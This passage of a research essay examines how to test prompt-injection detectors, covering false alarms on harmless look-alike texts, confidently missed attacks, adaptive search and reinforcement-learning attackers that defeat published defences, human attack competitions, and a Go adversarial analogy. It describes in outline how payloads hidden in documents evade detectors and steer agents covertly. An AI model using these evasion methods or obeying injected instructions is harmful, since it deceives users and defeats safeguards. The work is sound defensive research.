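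*Confidently Wrong* describes a similar failure in an early detector trained on short standalone prompts. The detector flagged nearly every document from an unfamiliar source because it had learned to recognise the kind of text it was trained on and treated anything else as an attack.

### Harmless text that looks like an attack

A finder that flags everything unfamiliar would have excellent recall on new payloads. Deepset's injection detector came close to this in Fomin's comparison, catching over 99.9 per cent of injections in documents and tool outputs while flagging 82.4 per cent of harmless texts. Fomin also tested Llama-3.1-8B, a general model, which caught 11 per cent of such injections with a plain prompt. When asked to act as a security analyst, it caught 93 per cent but also flagged 91.1 per cent of harmless BIPIA emails. Tests on new attacks therefore need harmless texts that are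 equally unfamiliar, and preferably some that resemble attacks.

Shire and Kim assembled 1,472 such texts. They wrote 600 themselves, including security lessons and technical documentation, and took 872 from public collections of prompts about security, instructions and related subjects. A second reviewer, who didn't see the first reviewer's labels, agreed with the first on whether a text was harmless for 199 of 200 sampled texts. DeBERTa flagged 48 per cent of Shire and Kim's own texts and 31 per cent of the public ones.

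Raising the threshold didn't solve this. In one training run, DeBERTa gave about a third of the harmless look-alikes an attack probability of at least 0.9. No threshold let any of the three trained detectors keep an F1 of at least 0.95 while flagging at most 10 per cent of the public texts. Instruction-like phrasing caused much of the problem. DeBERTa flagged 59.1 per cent of the public texts that assigned a role or gave a similar explicit command, compared with 24.7 per cent of the rest.

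An obvious remedy is to include harmless look-alikes in training. Shire and Kim added 419 purpose-written ones and retrained two detectors.

| Harmless texts flagged | DeBERTa before | DeBERTa after | DistilBERT before | DistilBERT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-written | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| From public collections | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |

The training nearly eliminated false alarms on texts like the added ones but made no clear difference on other texts. DistilBERT's improvement on the public texts was not statistically significant across five training runs. Using between 100 and 419 added examples made no consistent difference either. Training on harmless texts from public collections might work better, but Shire and Kim did not try it.

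I think this result weakens the earlier proposal to have the inserter write difficult innocent passages, because the finder might learn to dismiss that inserter's decoys and still flag a real manual. Genuine manuals, forms and exam papers from many sources seem like safer training material, with the decoys as a supplement.

### Mistakes made with high confidence

New payloads would be less of a problem if the finder reported low confidence when it missed one, because a person could then check the doubtful documents. *Confidently Wrong* tests whether detectors do this, using ProtectAI-v2, two sizes of Prompt-Guard-2, and Qwen2.5-7B, a general model prompted to act as a detector. Each detector's threshold flags about 1 per cent of harmless standalone prompts and stays fixed for all other material. The table shows the percentage of attacks each detector missed.

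| Attack | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | Prompt-Guard-2, 22M | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 13.6 | 1.0 | 8.3 | 8.1 |
| Standalone injections | 54.8 | 53.2 | 83.7 | 31.2 |
| Scams or misinformation added to a document | 65.0 | 21.7 | 90.0 | 46.7 |
| Instructions in a document that change the form of the answer | 69.3 | 69.3 | 96.7 | 80.5 |

The last two rows differ mainly in the payload's purpose. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 caught most payloads about scams and misinformation but missed most of those that only told a model to reply in another form, such as emojis. The finder in the training game would face many payloads without harmful-looking words, since even a request to shorten a contract's section on penalties could seriously harm someone reading the contract.

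When the detectors missed an attack, they rated it as almost certainly harmless. The paper's severity score, which averages 1 minus the attack probability over all missed attacks, was between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were enough misses to measure. The three smaller detectors had thresholds between 0.004 and 0.028, so any miss would have had a severity of at least 0.97. But the average attack probability for missed attacks was only about 0.001 to 0.007, usually well below the threshold, so sending only uncertain cases to a person would have caught few of them. A court or journal using a finder should also check a random sample of the documents it marks as clean.

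A model can miss an attack because its threshold is badly set or because its scores don't separate attacked documents from clean ones. On instructions that change the form of the answer, Qwen2.5-7B had an AUC of 0.909, so it usually ranked attacked documents above clean ones, and a threshold suited to documents might recover many of the misses. ProtectAI-v2 had an AUC of 0.42, which is worse than guessing. With a new threshold that flagged 1 per cent of the clean documents, it would have missed 99.3 per cent of these attacks. Because no threshold can correct such a poor ranking, only different training might reduce these misses.

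It also matters whether the missed payloads would have worked. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses one probe to detect an injection and another to predict whether the model will follow it, because many injections fail. In *Confidently Wrong*, missed payloads succeeded against two target models about as often as caught ones, roughly two times in five for the two larger detectors. By contrast, in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), AI agents had ignored most of the attacks that the improved probe missed in new applications. A tester should report a finder's recall both on all payloads and on those that steer a test reader.

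### Where training does carry over

Some detectors do well on kinds of attack they were not trained on. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a detector of attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. In each test, the detector was trained on three of four attack families and tested on the remaining one. It caught an average of 99.98 per cent of the unfamiliar attacks with no false alarms. However, all four families had the same purpose, and the attacks were queries to a chatbot rather than passages hidden in documents.

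*Defusing Explosive Prompts* offers evidence closer to the finder's task. Its payloads take effect only when a stated condition is met, and a program assembles them from five lists of parts, including opening phrases, conditions and commands. The researchers kept 30 per cent of every list out of training, built the test payloads only from those parts and hid them in real emails. The detector found 88.0 per cent of these payloads, with a false-alarm rate of 4.7 per cent. Because every payload had the same basic structure, this shows that a detector can recognise a familiar type of attack in new wording, but not that it can recognise a different type.

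The same detector's AUC was 0.9999 on payloads presented without an email. According to the paper, a score this close to perfect could reflect either real generalisation or a shortcut, such as an accidental difference between the attacks and the harmless texts. The same caution applies to the 99.98 per cent for extraction attempts.

*AlignSentinel* (2026), which separates instructions that conflict with the intended task from those that agree with it, reports that its detector also works well on a benchmark from another source. This result and the low miss rates on jailbreaks in *Confidently Wrong* are consistent with the earlier finding on PIGuard that a detector can handle new wording when the attack's form is familiar. Training on varied payloads should help a finder to the same extent. The variety probably has to include purposes and document types, because hundreds of rewordings of one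 request for a favourable review would leave most of the earlier list untested.

### Separating style from meaning

A more direct test for learned habits changes either the style or the meaning of a text and keeps the other fixed. The tester needs payloads and harmless instructions, each in both the inserter's style and another style, which makes four groups. The figures below are invented to show the calculation.

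| Share flagged | Inserter's style | Another style |
|---|---|---|
| Payloads | 95% | 60% |
| Harmless instructions | 40% | 5% |

The effect of meaning is the average for payloads minus the average for harmless instructions, or 77.5 − 22.5 = 55 percentage points. The effect of style is the average for the inserter's style minus the average for the other style, or 67.5 − 32.5 = 35 points. This finder recognises something about payloads in general but also depends heavily on the inserter's habits. If it had learned only one of the two, the effect of the other would be close to zero.

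The rewriting needs strict rules. In their work on marking malicious sentences, Liu and colleagues have a model rewrite each payload in a named style, keeping the requested action the same and adding no filler to help it blend in. They use the rewrites for training, but the rules would suit a test just as well. The tester should then repeat the steering test, because a gentler wording may no longer work. In *Confidently Wrong*, automatic rewording raised two detectors' miss rates to 87 and 99 per cent, but it also roughly halved the payloads' success against a target model. A rewriting model also has its own style, so the tester should have it rewrite some payloads in the inserter's style as a control.

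Several studies have tested whether detectors flag harmless text written in an attacker's style. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* put harmless notices into two templates that had appeared only in attacks in the training data. The table shows the median share of these notices that each probe flagged.

| Harmless notices | Applications seen in training | New applications |
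|---|---|---|
| Attack-only templates, standard probe | 92% | 69% |
| Attack-only templates, probe trained with look-alikes | 49% | 21% |
| The template used for those look-alikes, same probe | 11% | 10% |

The standard probe had evidently learned to treat the templates as signs of an attack. Training with harmless look-alikes helped most in the template used for those look-alikes and only partly in the others, much as in Shire and Kim's experiment. The paper proposes including harmless training examples in every template. This supports having the inserter write some legitimate instructions, as proposed earlier, so that its style no longer marks an instruction as an attack.

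*False Sense of Security* (2025) found a similar weakness in probes that detect malicious requests to a chatbot. One probe's accuracy fell from about 99 per cent to between 8 and 25 per cent on versions of four test collections that controlled for phrasing and trigger words. The requests were made directly to the chatbot, so accuracy may fall by a different amount for payloads in documents.

If every encoded passage in training is a payload, the finder may learn to flag any encoded text, including a harmless attachment or a product code. Testers can also check for this by encoding harmless text, such as recipes. If the finder flags encoded payloads and encoded recipes equally often, it is detecting the encoding. If it flags only the payloads, it has probably decoded both. If it flags neither, the tester should check whether it can decode the text at all. Some users might accept a finder that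 flags all encoded text, since a contract rarely needs any, but it should then report "unreadable text" and not claim to have found an instruction.

### Can a classifier tell which attacker wrote a payload?

A tester can also train a separate classifier to identify which inserter produced each payload. If it does no better than chance on payloads with the same purpose and length, the payloads probably contain few inserter-specific patterns for a finder to learn. High accuracy would show that such patterns exist, but not that the finder relies on them.

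Fomin's probes come close to this test. A classifier identified the dataset an example came from with 96.6 per cent accuracy, although datasets differ in format and subject as well as authorship. In *Confidently Wrong*, another classifier almost perfectly separated the standalone injections from every other group of attacks, including the jailbreaks that the detectors handled well. How easily a classifier can tell an attack from others is therefore a poor guide to whether a detector will miss it.

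The tester can combine this classifier with the rewriting test to find out whether the finder relies on such habits. If the finder catches more of a new inserter's payloads after they are rewritten in the familiar inserter's style, it is relying on style. If recall stays low, the finder is more likely missing the payloads because of their purpose or placement.

Some test payloads should come from people who have never seen the inserter's work. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses public collections of attacks instead of generated ones, partly to avoid building in the researchers' assumptions about how attackers write. It tests detectors on attacks mixed with deliberately misleading harmless prompts and, separately, on a collection without such prompts. A finder should face both tests, with long documents instead of prompts.

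## Testing a finished finder with new attackers

Public collections of attacks have a weakness as tests, because their payloads were written before the finder existed. Someone hiding an instruction in a contract can write it afterwards and, if the finder is a commercial product, run drafts through it and submit one that it misses.

Testing with new attackers matters even when a finder's recall is high. Suppose a finder catches 990 of the 1,000 payloads in a collection, for a recall of 99 per cent. An attacker who discovers one of the ten missed payloads can reuse it in every document, and recall against that attacker falls to nearly zero. A fixed test doesn't capture this risk because it measures the finder's average performance, and an attacker with time to experiment will look for the payloads it misses.

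### Twelve defences against attackers that adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences, six of which are detectors. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers, Model Armor is a proprietary Google product, and DataSentinel uses the secret-key method described earlier. The sixth, MELON, runs an AI agent twice, replacing the user's task with a harmless summarising one the second time, and raises an alarm if the agent repeats any action from the first run. The other six defences add protective instructions to the prompt or train the model to resist attacks.

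All the attackers follow the same general loop of proposing a payload, testing it and revising the most promising attempts. A gradient-based attacker uses the target model's internal calculations to choose its changes. A reinforcement-learning attacker updates its own weights after each batch of attempts, and a search attacker has a language model rewrite earlier attempts. Nasr and colleagues also held an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

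Attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. The table gives results for an agent running on Gemini-2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is a standard AgentDojo template.

| Detector | Success of fixed attack | Success of search attacker | Median tries to first success | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
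| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

The search attacker's advantage comes partly from better payloads and partly from more tries, though a real attacker can also keep trying. The fixed attack had one try at each case, while the search attacker had up to 800 and succeeded if any of them worked.

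A payload had to get past the detector and then control the agent to count as a success, so these figures are not the detectors' miss rates. Comparing them with the attacker's success against the unprotected agent better shows what each detector added. Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor and MELON lowered the search attacker's success by only 6 to 11 percentage points. PIGuard lowered it by 29 points, but the agent then completed barely half as many of its users' tasks. Many successful payloads did not look harmful, and Nasr and colleagues argue that the detectors could not have flagged them without raising many more false alarms.

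An attacker trained with reinforcement learning got past DataSentinel in every case on two of the seven tasks from the detector's original tests. The target system then did the attacker's task with over 80 per cent accuracy, about as well as an undefended system. The attacker scored poorly until it found a few payloads that partly worked and quickly improved on them, so a tester who had stopped early would have reported that the detector was robust.

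Adversarial training may still work despite these failures. Nasr and colleagues point out that in image recognition, training on a fixed set of attacks failed repeatedly, while training that searched for new attacks as it went produced robust models. Those models were robust only to the kinds of attack the training had searched. The training game also searches for new attacks, so its value depends on how wide a range of payloads the inserter tries.

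People and the search attacker both attempted 29 of the cases. The search attacker succeeded in 69 per cent of them, and at least one person succeeded in every case. But that compares one program with hundreds of people. Of the three people who attempted all 29 cases, the best succeeded in 75 per cent, and the other two did worse than the search attacker.

The success rate of human attackers' submissions is a poor measure of a defence. With Gemini-2.5 Flash running the agent, 9.3 per cent of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8 per cent with it. PromptGuard is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the people who entered the two challenges probably differed in skill or effort. A better measure is how many cases people eventually break and how many attempts they need.

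### Why a weak attacker makes a defence look strong

Training an attacker against one defence is easier to repeat than a competition, but the result depends heavily on the attacker. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) compared several attackers on Meta-SecAlign-8B, which was trained to ignore injections but failed on the synthetic papers in *LongPIBench*. The table gives the average success of a single payload over 13 sets of tasks, six of them with long inputs.

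| Attacker | Average success |
|---|---|
| Fixed direct instruction | 4% |
| Best of three search methods | 21% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 5% |
| RL-Hammer, an earlier reinforcement-learning attacker | 48% |
| PISmith | 87% |

An attacker trained with standard reinforcement learning did barely better than a fixed instruction. Nearly all of its early attempts failed, so it had few successes to learn from and settled on minor variations of those. PISmith's training encourages variety while successes are rare, and gives each rare success more weight in the update. Without the encouragement, average success fell to 9 per cent, and without the extra weight it fell to 57 per cent.

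A tester who used only the standard method would have concluded that Meta-SecAlign-8B resists 95 per cent of attacks. The estimate of exploitability in *CoER*, where the attacker rarely succeeded, may also be too low.

PISmith's attacker trained on 100 question-answering examples from one of the 13 sets. On a set of long documents where users had asked for only the answer, a single payload still worked 61 per cent of the time, and at least one of ten worked 99 per cent of the time. Adding 200 training examples from two other sets raised average single-payload success from 87 to 99 per cent. A test report should therefore include both the attackers' training data and the number of tries they had.

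Yin and colleagues also attacked a different model protected by several defences, including PIGuard, PromptGuard and DataSentinel. None combined low attack success with good performance on clean inputs, and the ones that resisted attacks best also blocked a lot of harmless text.

*Learning to Inject* presents AutoInject, an attacker with only 1.5 billion parameters. Because most payloads fail outright, a second model compares each new one with the best so far, which lets the attacker learn from failures that came close. With up to 260 queries per case, AutoInject succeeded in 58 per cent of AgentDojo cases against Gemini-2.5-Flash, compared with 24 per cent for the best template. Against GPT-5-nano, it succeeded in 11.5 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent for the best template.

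On a selection of the hardest AgentDojo tasks, AutoInject succeeded 21.9 per cent of the time against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a larger version of the model that PISmith attacked. The best template succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time. The test probably had only 32 cases, since these percentages match seven successes for AutoInject and one for the template.

Nasr and colleagues' search attacker beat the same 70-billion-parameter model in 96 per cent of its cases. Part of the gap must come from AutoInject's cases being harder. The search attacker's larger budget explains little, because the attacker needed a median of only 37 tries. But it used a far more capable model to write its payloads, and it could see the target's output.

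Search isn't always stronger, though. *Learning to Inject* also compares AutoInject with a reconstruction of the search method, using the same budget and the same model to write the payloads. On banking tasks with GPT-5-nano as the target, AutoInject succeeded 36.6 per cent of the time and the search method 13.9 per cent. A finder that withstands one of these attackers may still fail badly against the other.

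Attackers that adapt can also reverse the ranking of two defences. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compares two ways of teaching a model to respond as if an injection weren't there. One trains the model's written output, and the other trains its internal activity just before it starts to answer. The researchers trained a separate attacker against each defended model, giving each attacker about 19,200 attempts.

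In one fixed test on GPT-OSS-20B, attacks succeeded 4.4 per cent of the time after output training and 29.6 per cent after training on the internal activity. But activity training did better against the trained attackers, with at least one of eight payloads working in 40 of 108 cases (37.0 per cent), compared with 62 (57.4 per cent) after output training. On Gemma-4-E4B, both methods reduced the success of fixed attacks almost to zero, but neither withstood a trained attacker.

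A developer who used a fixed test to choose between two versions of a finder could therefore pick the wrong one. The evidence is limited because all the attackers started from the same small model and tried to make the target begin its answer with one particular word.

### Attacks written by people

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that collected attacks from 464 people. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. In most of the 41 scenarios, the payload had to make an AI agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user.

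Attack success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants kept succeeding at a fairly steady rate against every model and showed no sign of running out of ideas. Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind because the participants could see the whole conversation before the injection and knew exactly which action they had to cause, and real attackers usually know less.

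The organisers then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on every other model, between 44 and 81 per cent of the time depending on the model. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5. So attacks that have fooled only a weak model are a poor test of a finder meant to protect stronger ones.

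Only 95 of the attacks are public, and these beat the Qwen model but failed on every closed model. The organisers shared the full data with the UK and US government AI institutes, and they offer to run evaluations on the whole benchmark. Even the full set would need adapting, because its payloads are in emails, code and web pages, not in contracts of several hundred pages. The people who wrote the attacks also never saw the finder. The competition may be more useful as an example of how to recruit people to attack the finder itself.

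It also shows that successful attacks often failed when the organisers repeated them on the same model. A single run can therefore mislead, so a tester should run each payload several times.

### Go programs that stopped every attacker they knew

Research on Go provides a close parallel to the training game and includes cross-play results. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human, but in 2023 researchers trained an attacker that beat it in 97 per cent of games. The attacker loses to amateurs, but it can lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then capture the ring, because KataGo doesn't detect the danger.

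In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried to train this weakness away. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. By the end, KataGo could beat all eight earlier attackers if it had time for a modest search before each move. Newer attackers also did better than older ones against past versions of KataGo, so the cross-play table shows steady progress without the cycling described for rock-paper-scissors.

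They then froze the final program and trained a new attacker against it. This attacker started from an early copy of the original attacker, saved before the original had learned the ring, and never played against the intermediate versions of KataGo. It won 81 per cent of games, and its training used less than 5 per cent of the computing used to train the defended program.

The training had some benefit. When the defended program searched eight times as much before each move, the new attacker won only 4 per cent of games. But the ninth attacker from the original series won 42 per cent even against a far longer search.

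The new attacker had found another version of the ring. To human players, the versions look much alike and the same defence works against all of them, but KataGo had learned to handle only particular ones. Training KataGo on hand-picked positions stopped the original attacker from winning any games, but training the attacker further raised its win rate to 92 per cent. A separate attacker won 91 per cent of games against a KataGo trained this way, using a trick that didn't involve rings.

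A finder most resembles a self-play player in how it is trained. Both learn from a series of related opponents and can score highly against all of them. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play leaves blind spots because a player that meets only copies of itself has little reason to explore. The same concern applies to a finder that shares a base model with its inserter.

Go should also be easier to defend than documents. A Go program is already superhuman, its opponent has a limited number of legal moves, and resisting attacks doesn't conflict with playing well. In a document, a payload can use any wording, and making the finder more sensitive causes more false alarms.

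In other respects, a finder is easier to defend than KataGo. The Go attacker could consult KataGo's network while choosing each move, but a court could limit how often outsiders query its finder. A payload also has to work on the target system, not just go unnoticed, and a finder can refer doubtful cases to a person. The Go results are therefore a good reason to test a finder with an attacker from outside the training series, but they don't predict how often that attacker would win.

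### A full test

No published test covers all of this for a finder. The steps below combine the methods of the studies above.

1. Freeze the whole finder, including its weights, its prompt, the program that cleans the text and the way it divides documents into chunks.
2. Set the threshold so that the finder flags a fixed share of clean documents, such as 1 per cent, and confirm the rate on clean documents not used to set it. Manuals and forms should be among them.
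3. Prepare an untrained finder as a baseline, with the same base model, prompt and tools, and set its threshold to give the same false-alarm rate.
4. Choose new attackers from several model families other than the inserter's. Some should learn by reinforcement and others should search, and none should see the inserter's payloads.
5. Give each attacker a stated budget, for example 800 queries per document, and state what it learns from each query. An attacker that sees the finder's confidence has a much easier task than one that sees only a verdict.
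6. Recruit people, explain how the finder works and pay them for payloads that get through.
7. Count a payload only if it passes the steering test, and have a person read a sample of the winners. One of Nasr and colleagues' attackers raised its score just by repeating a phrase many times.
8. Fill in a cross-play table with every saved inserter, every new attacker and the human group on one side, and the untrained, intermediate and final finders on the other.

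Each new attacker should train separately against the untrained finder and the final finder, with the same budget for each, as in Shah and colleagues' experiments. If it trained only against the final finder and the tester replayed its payloads on the untrained one, the untrained finder would look better than it is, because the attacker had never trained to evade it. Training against the untrained finder also shows whether the attacker is capable. In Shah and colleagues' tests, the attackers beat undefended models nearly every time, so their failures against defended models were evidence that the defenses worked.

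Recall may fall against new attackers because they are unfamiliar to the finder or because they trained against a finder that no longer changes. To tell which, the tester can continue training the original inserter against the frozen finder with the same budget. If recall falls as far as it does with new attackers, the finder had kept up with the inserter only because it was learning too. If recall stays high, the drop with new attackers comes from their unfamiliarity.

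Every attacker should be given the same documents and goals, and the hold-out tests described earlier can cover changes in purpose or document type.

### A worked example

The following figures are invented. They show recall with both finders set to a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

| Source of payloads | Untrained finder | Trained finder | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training attacker (the inserter) | 68% | 96% | +28 |
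| New attacker, model family A | 70% | 85% | +15 |
| New attacker, model family B | 70% | 74% | +4 |
| New attacker, model family C | 67% | 66% | −1 |
| People | 65% | 59% | −6 |
| Average of the four new sources | 68% | 71% | +3 |

Training raised recall by 28 points on the inserter's payloads but by an average of only 3 points on new attackers' payloads, so about 11 per cent of the gain transferred. The other 25 points came from learning to recognise this particular inserter.

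This conclusion depends on the untrained baseline. Without it, a tester would see only that the trained finder catches 71 per cent of new payloads and might credit the training, although the untrained finder already caught 68 per cent. If the untrained finder had caught only 50 per cent, the same 71 per cent would mean that 21 of the 28 points had transferred.

The average also hides differences that matter to users. Training helped considerably against family A but seems to have made the finder worse against human attackers. An attacker can use whatever method works best, so the report should give the lowest recall, 59 per cent, alongside the average.

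### How many payloads are enough

Suppose each source in the example supplied 300 independent payloads for each finder. The change would then be 28 points for the inserter, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 6 points either way, and 3 points for the four new sources together, with a margin of about 4. The test would show that most of the gain had failed to transfer, but not whether any of it had transferred.

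A perfect score also leaves some doubt. If a finder misses a share p of payloads, and the trials are independent, the probability that it catches all of 300 is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

A finder that misses 1 per cent of payloads has a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, of catching all 300 payloads in a test. If a finder misses none of the 300, the tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that its miss rate is below about 1 per cent. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of payloads, so showing that the miss rate is below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 payloads without a miss.

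A miss rate of 1 per cent may be acceptable if each attacker gets one attempt, but an attacker who can submit 70 independent payloads would get at least one past the finder about half the time.

The false-alarm rate is uncertain in the same way. If the finder flags 10 of 1,000 clean documents, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.5 and 1.8 per cent. Two finders with the same measured rate may therefore have different true rates, which would distort the comparison of their recall.

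All these calculations assume independent trials, but payloads from one attacker are rarely independent. In the public competition, Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 successful attacks, all written by one person, that differed by only a few words and worked in 21 scenarios. A finder would probably catch nearly all of them or miss nearly all of them, depending on whether it recognised the shared template, so testing it on all 63 would provide little more information than testing it on one.

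A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough correction. If n payloads fall into groups of m similar ones, and r measures how strongly the results within a group agree, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely, then

effective number of trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r).

For 300 payloads in ten groups of 30, with r = 0.5, this gives 300/15.5, or about 19 independent trials. With no misses, the tester could rule out only miss rates above about 15 per cent. If the results within each group always agreed, there would be only ten independent trials and the limit would be about 26 per cent.

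If the finder misses nothing, the tester also can't estimate r from the results, because all the groups look the same. The tester has to assume a value or reduce the overlap in advance by grouping similar payloads and counting each group once. Payloads from a single search are also related, because each attempt builds on the ones before it, so the tester can treat each document as one trial and record whether the attacker got past the finder before using up its budget.

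The same reasoning applies to the attackers. The invented test used three new models and one group of people, so it provides only four observations of how the finder performs against an unfamiliar source, no matter how many payloads each source writes. Recall ranged from 59 to 85 per cent across those four, so testing a fifth source would probably reveal more than collecting another thousand payloads from the first.
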